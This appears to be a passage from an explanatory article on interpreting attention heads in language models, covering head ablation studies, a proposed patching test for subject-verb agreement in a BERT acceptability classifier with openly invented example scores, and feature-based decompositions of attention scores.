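Results from newer models are mixed. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* tested seven models by switching off the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon. This lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.8% in a DeepSeek model to 20.9% in a Gemma model.

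Amplifying the outputs of the three main heads that Kumon and Yanaka identified in Pythia 1B (7.5, 7.6 and 9.2) also improved subject–verb agreement, but only when a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated the subject from the verb, as in the running example. These heads may help with distant grammatical links in general. Kumon and Yanaka found the same heads when the test sentences used a new vocabulary, whereas a method that needed training to find important components gave much less stable results.

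By contrast, when Timkey and Linzen changed only which tokens GPT-2's syntax heads attended to, the model's predictions mostly stayed correct. A head's output may therefore matter even when its attention map explains little.

### A patching test for *keys* and *is*

No published study appears to have patched individual heads in a BERT acceptability classifier, but the test is easy to design. Take a BERT fine-tuned on CoLA and use as its score *s* the logarithm of the probability of "acceptable" divided by the probability of "unacceptable". A positive score means that the classifier accepts the sentence. Then copy one head's output from the *are* sentence into the *is* sentence and calculate how much of the difference it restores:

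$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{is}}}{s_{\text{are}} - s_{\text{is}}}$$

A head's output depends on both its attention weights and its value vectors, so the researcher should also copy each of these separately. In an invented example, suppose the correct sentence scores 2.0, which is an 88% probability of "acceptable", and the faulty one scores −1.0, or 27%.

| Copied from the *are* sentence | Score of the *is* sentence | Difference restored |
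|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.0 | 0% |
| The head's attention weights | −0.9 | 3% |
| The head's value vectors | 0.2 | 40% |
| The head's whole output | 0.5 | 50% |
| The whole output of a random head in the same layer | −0.85 | 5% |

These results would show that the head affects the verdict, but its attention map would not explain why, because the head reads from nearly the same positions in both sentences and collects different information there. If copying the attention weights alone restored 45%, the change in attention would itself affect the verdict, and comparing the two maps would be worthwhile. If copying the whole output restored almost nothing, either the head is irrelevant or other heads carry the same information, so the next step would be to patch groups of heads. If the random head restored as much as the chosen one, there would be no reason to single out the chosen head.

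A successful patch doesn't show what the head carries. It could be the verb's number, the subject's number, or a signal that the two don't match. Patching from other donor sentences can distinguish these possibilities. The table shows whether the patch should make the classifier more likely to accept the recipient, which is always *The keys to the cabinet is on the table*.

| Donor sentence begins | Head carries the verb's number | Head carries the subject's number | Head carries a mismatch signal |
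|---|---|---|---|
| *The keys to the cabinet are* | Yes | No | Yes |
| *The key to the cabinet are* | Yes | Yes | No |
| *The key to the cabinet is* | No | Yes | Yes |

The donor sentence in the second row is unacceptable. If the head's output from that sentence makes the classifier accept the recipient, the output can't be a finished judgement of acceptability. It must contain information, such as that the verb is plural, which later layers compare with the rest of the sentence. Real heads may output a mixture of the two, so the results would rarely be this clear.

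A researcher would need many such pairs, with separate sets for choosing and testing the heads. They would also have to leave out pairs that the classifier scores almost equally, because dividing by a tiny difference produces meaningless percentages.

For the misspelled sentence, the donor should be the correct sentence with *keys* split into *key* and *##s*, so that the token positions line up. The test also requires a classifier that rejects the misspelled sentence, which training on CoLA may not produce.

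### Why a head attends where it does

Patching can show that a link matters but not what caused the head to make it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 address this by splitting attention scores into parts. They treat a token's vector as a sum of features, which are directions that often correspond to recognizable properties such as "plural" or "noun". The score before the softmax multiplies a query by a key, so it can be written as a sum over pairs of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

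$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} z_{ia}\, z_{jb}\, s_{ab} + \text{bias terms}$$

Here *z* is the strength of a feature at a token, and *s* is how strongly the head responds when the token receiving information has feature *a* and the token supplying it has feature *b*. The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for the score between the verb and *keys*.

| Feature of the verb | Feature of *keys* | Contribution with *are* | Contribution with *is* |
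|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Subject noun | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Plural | Plural | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| All other pairs and bias terms | | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total score | | 2.0 | 2.0 |

This head attends to subjects whether or not they agree with the verb. If the plural pair contributed 1.5 instead, the link would depend on agreement and weaken when *is* replaced *are*. An ordinary attention map of the correct sentence can't distinguish the two cases.

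*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, adds this kind of explanation to attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model lead to a particular output. Earlier graphs could include the information a head moved, but they didn't explain why the head attended to the position that information came from. The combined graph comes closer to explaining a verdict than an attention map does, because it continues to the output.

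Other methods also look for the relevant directions. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify small sets of features that earlier parts of a model write into a token and that a later head reads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features that have to match in the query and the key for a head to give a high score. It also calculates how much of the score these features leave unexplained, which helps guard against explanations based on features that account for only a small part of it.

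*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further before analyzing it, so that its heads make fewer connections. In one example, a text about opposites and large quantities, a few heads link features for "large" and "opposite" at one position with features for quantities and comparisons at another. Fewer links are easier to explain, but these come from the retrained model, and the original may have worked differently.

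All these methods depend on the features having the right labels. To apply them to the running example, researchers would need features for a BERT fine-tuned on acceptability. They would also have to intervene on a feature labelled "plural" to check that it changes how the model treats number.

### Using maps to find hypotheses

Attention maps are still useful for deciding what to test. BERT produces all 144 maps in one pass, while patching every head, alone and in groups, takes many more passes. The weights are also part of the computation, and in Serrano and Smith's experiments, the item with the most weight usually affected the model's output more than one chosen at random.

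Bastings and Filippova's objection applies when the aim is to find the words that influenced a verdict. Gradients and changes to the input are better suited to that. But ranking words by influence doesn't show how information about *keys* might reach *is*, while an attention map at least suggests a route.

Maps can also show that a head's effect has an uninteresting explanation. Finlayson and colleagues found by ablation that a head in GPT-2's first layer affected agreement, and its attention pattern showed that it always focused on the second word. Without the map, they could have taken it for a head that finds subjects. Putting an adverb at the start of the sentence would test this, since the subject *keys* would no longer be the second word.

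An attention map is most useful when it leads to a prediction that can fail. If a head in layer 9 puts 0.60 of the verb's attention on *keys*, a researcher might predict that patching that head from the *are* sentence will raise the acceptability score more than patching random heads from the same layer. If it doesn't, the link in the map doesn't explain the verdict.
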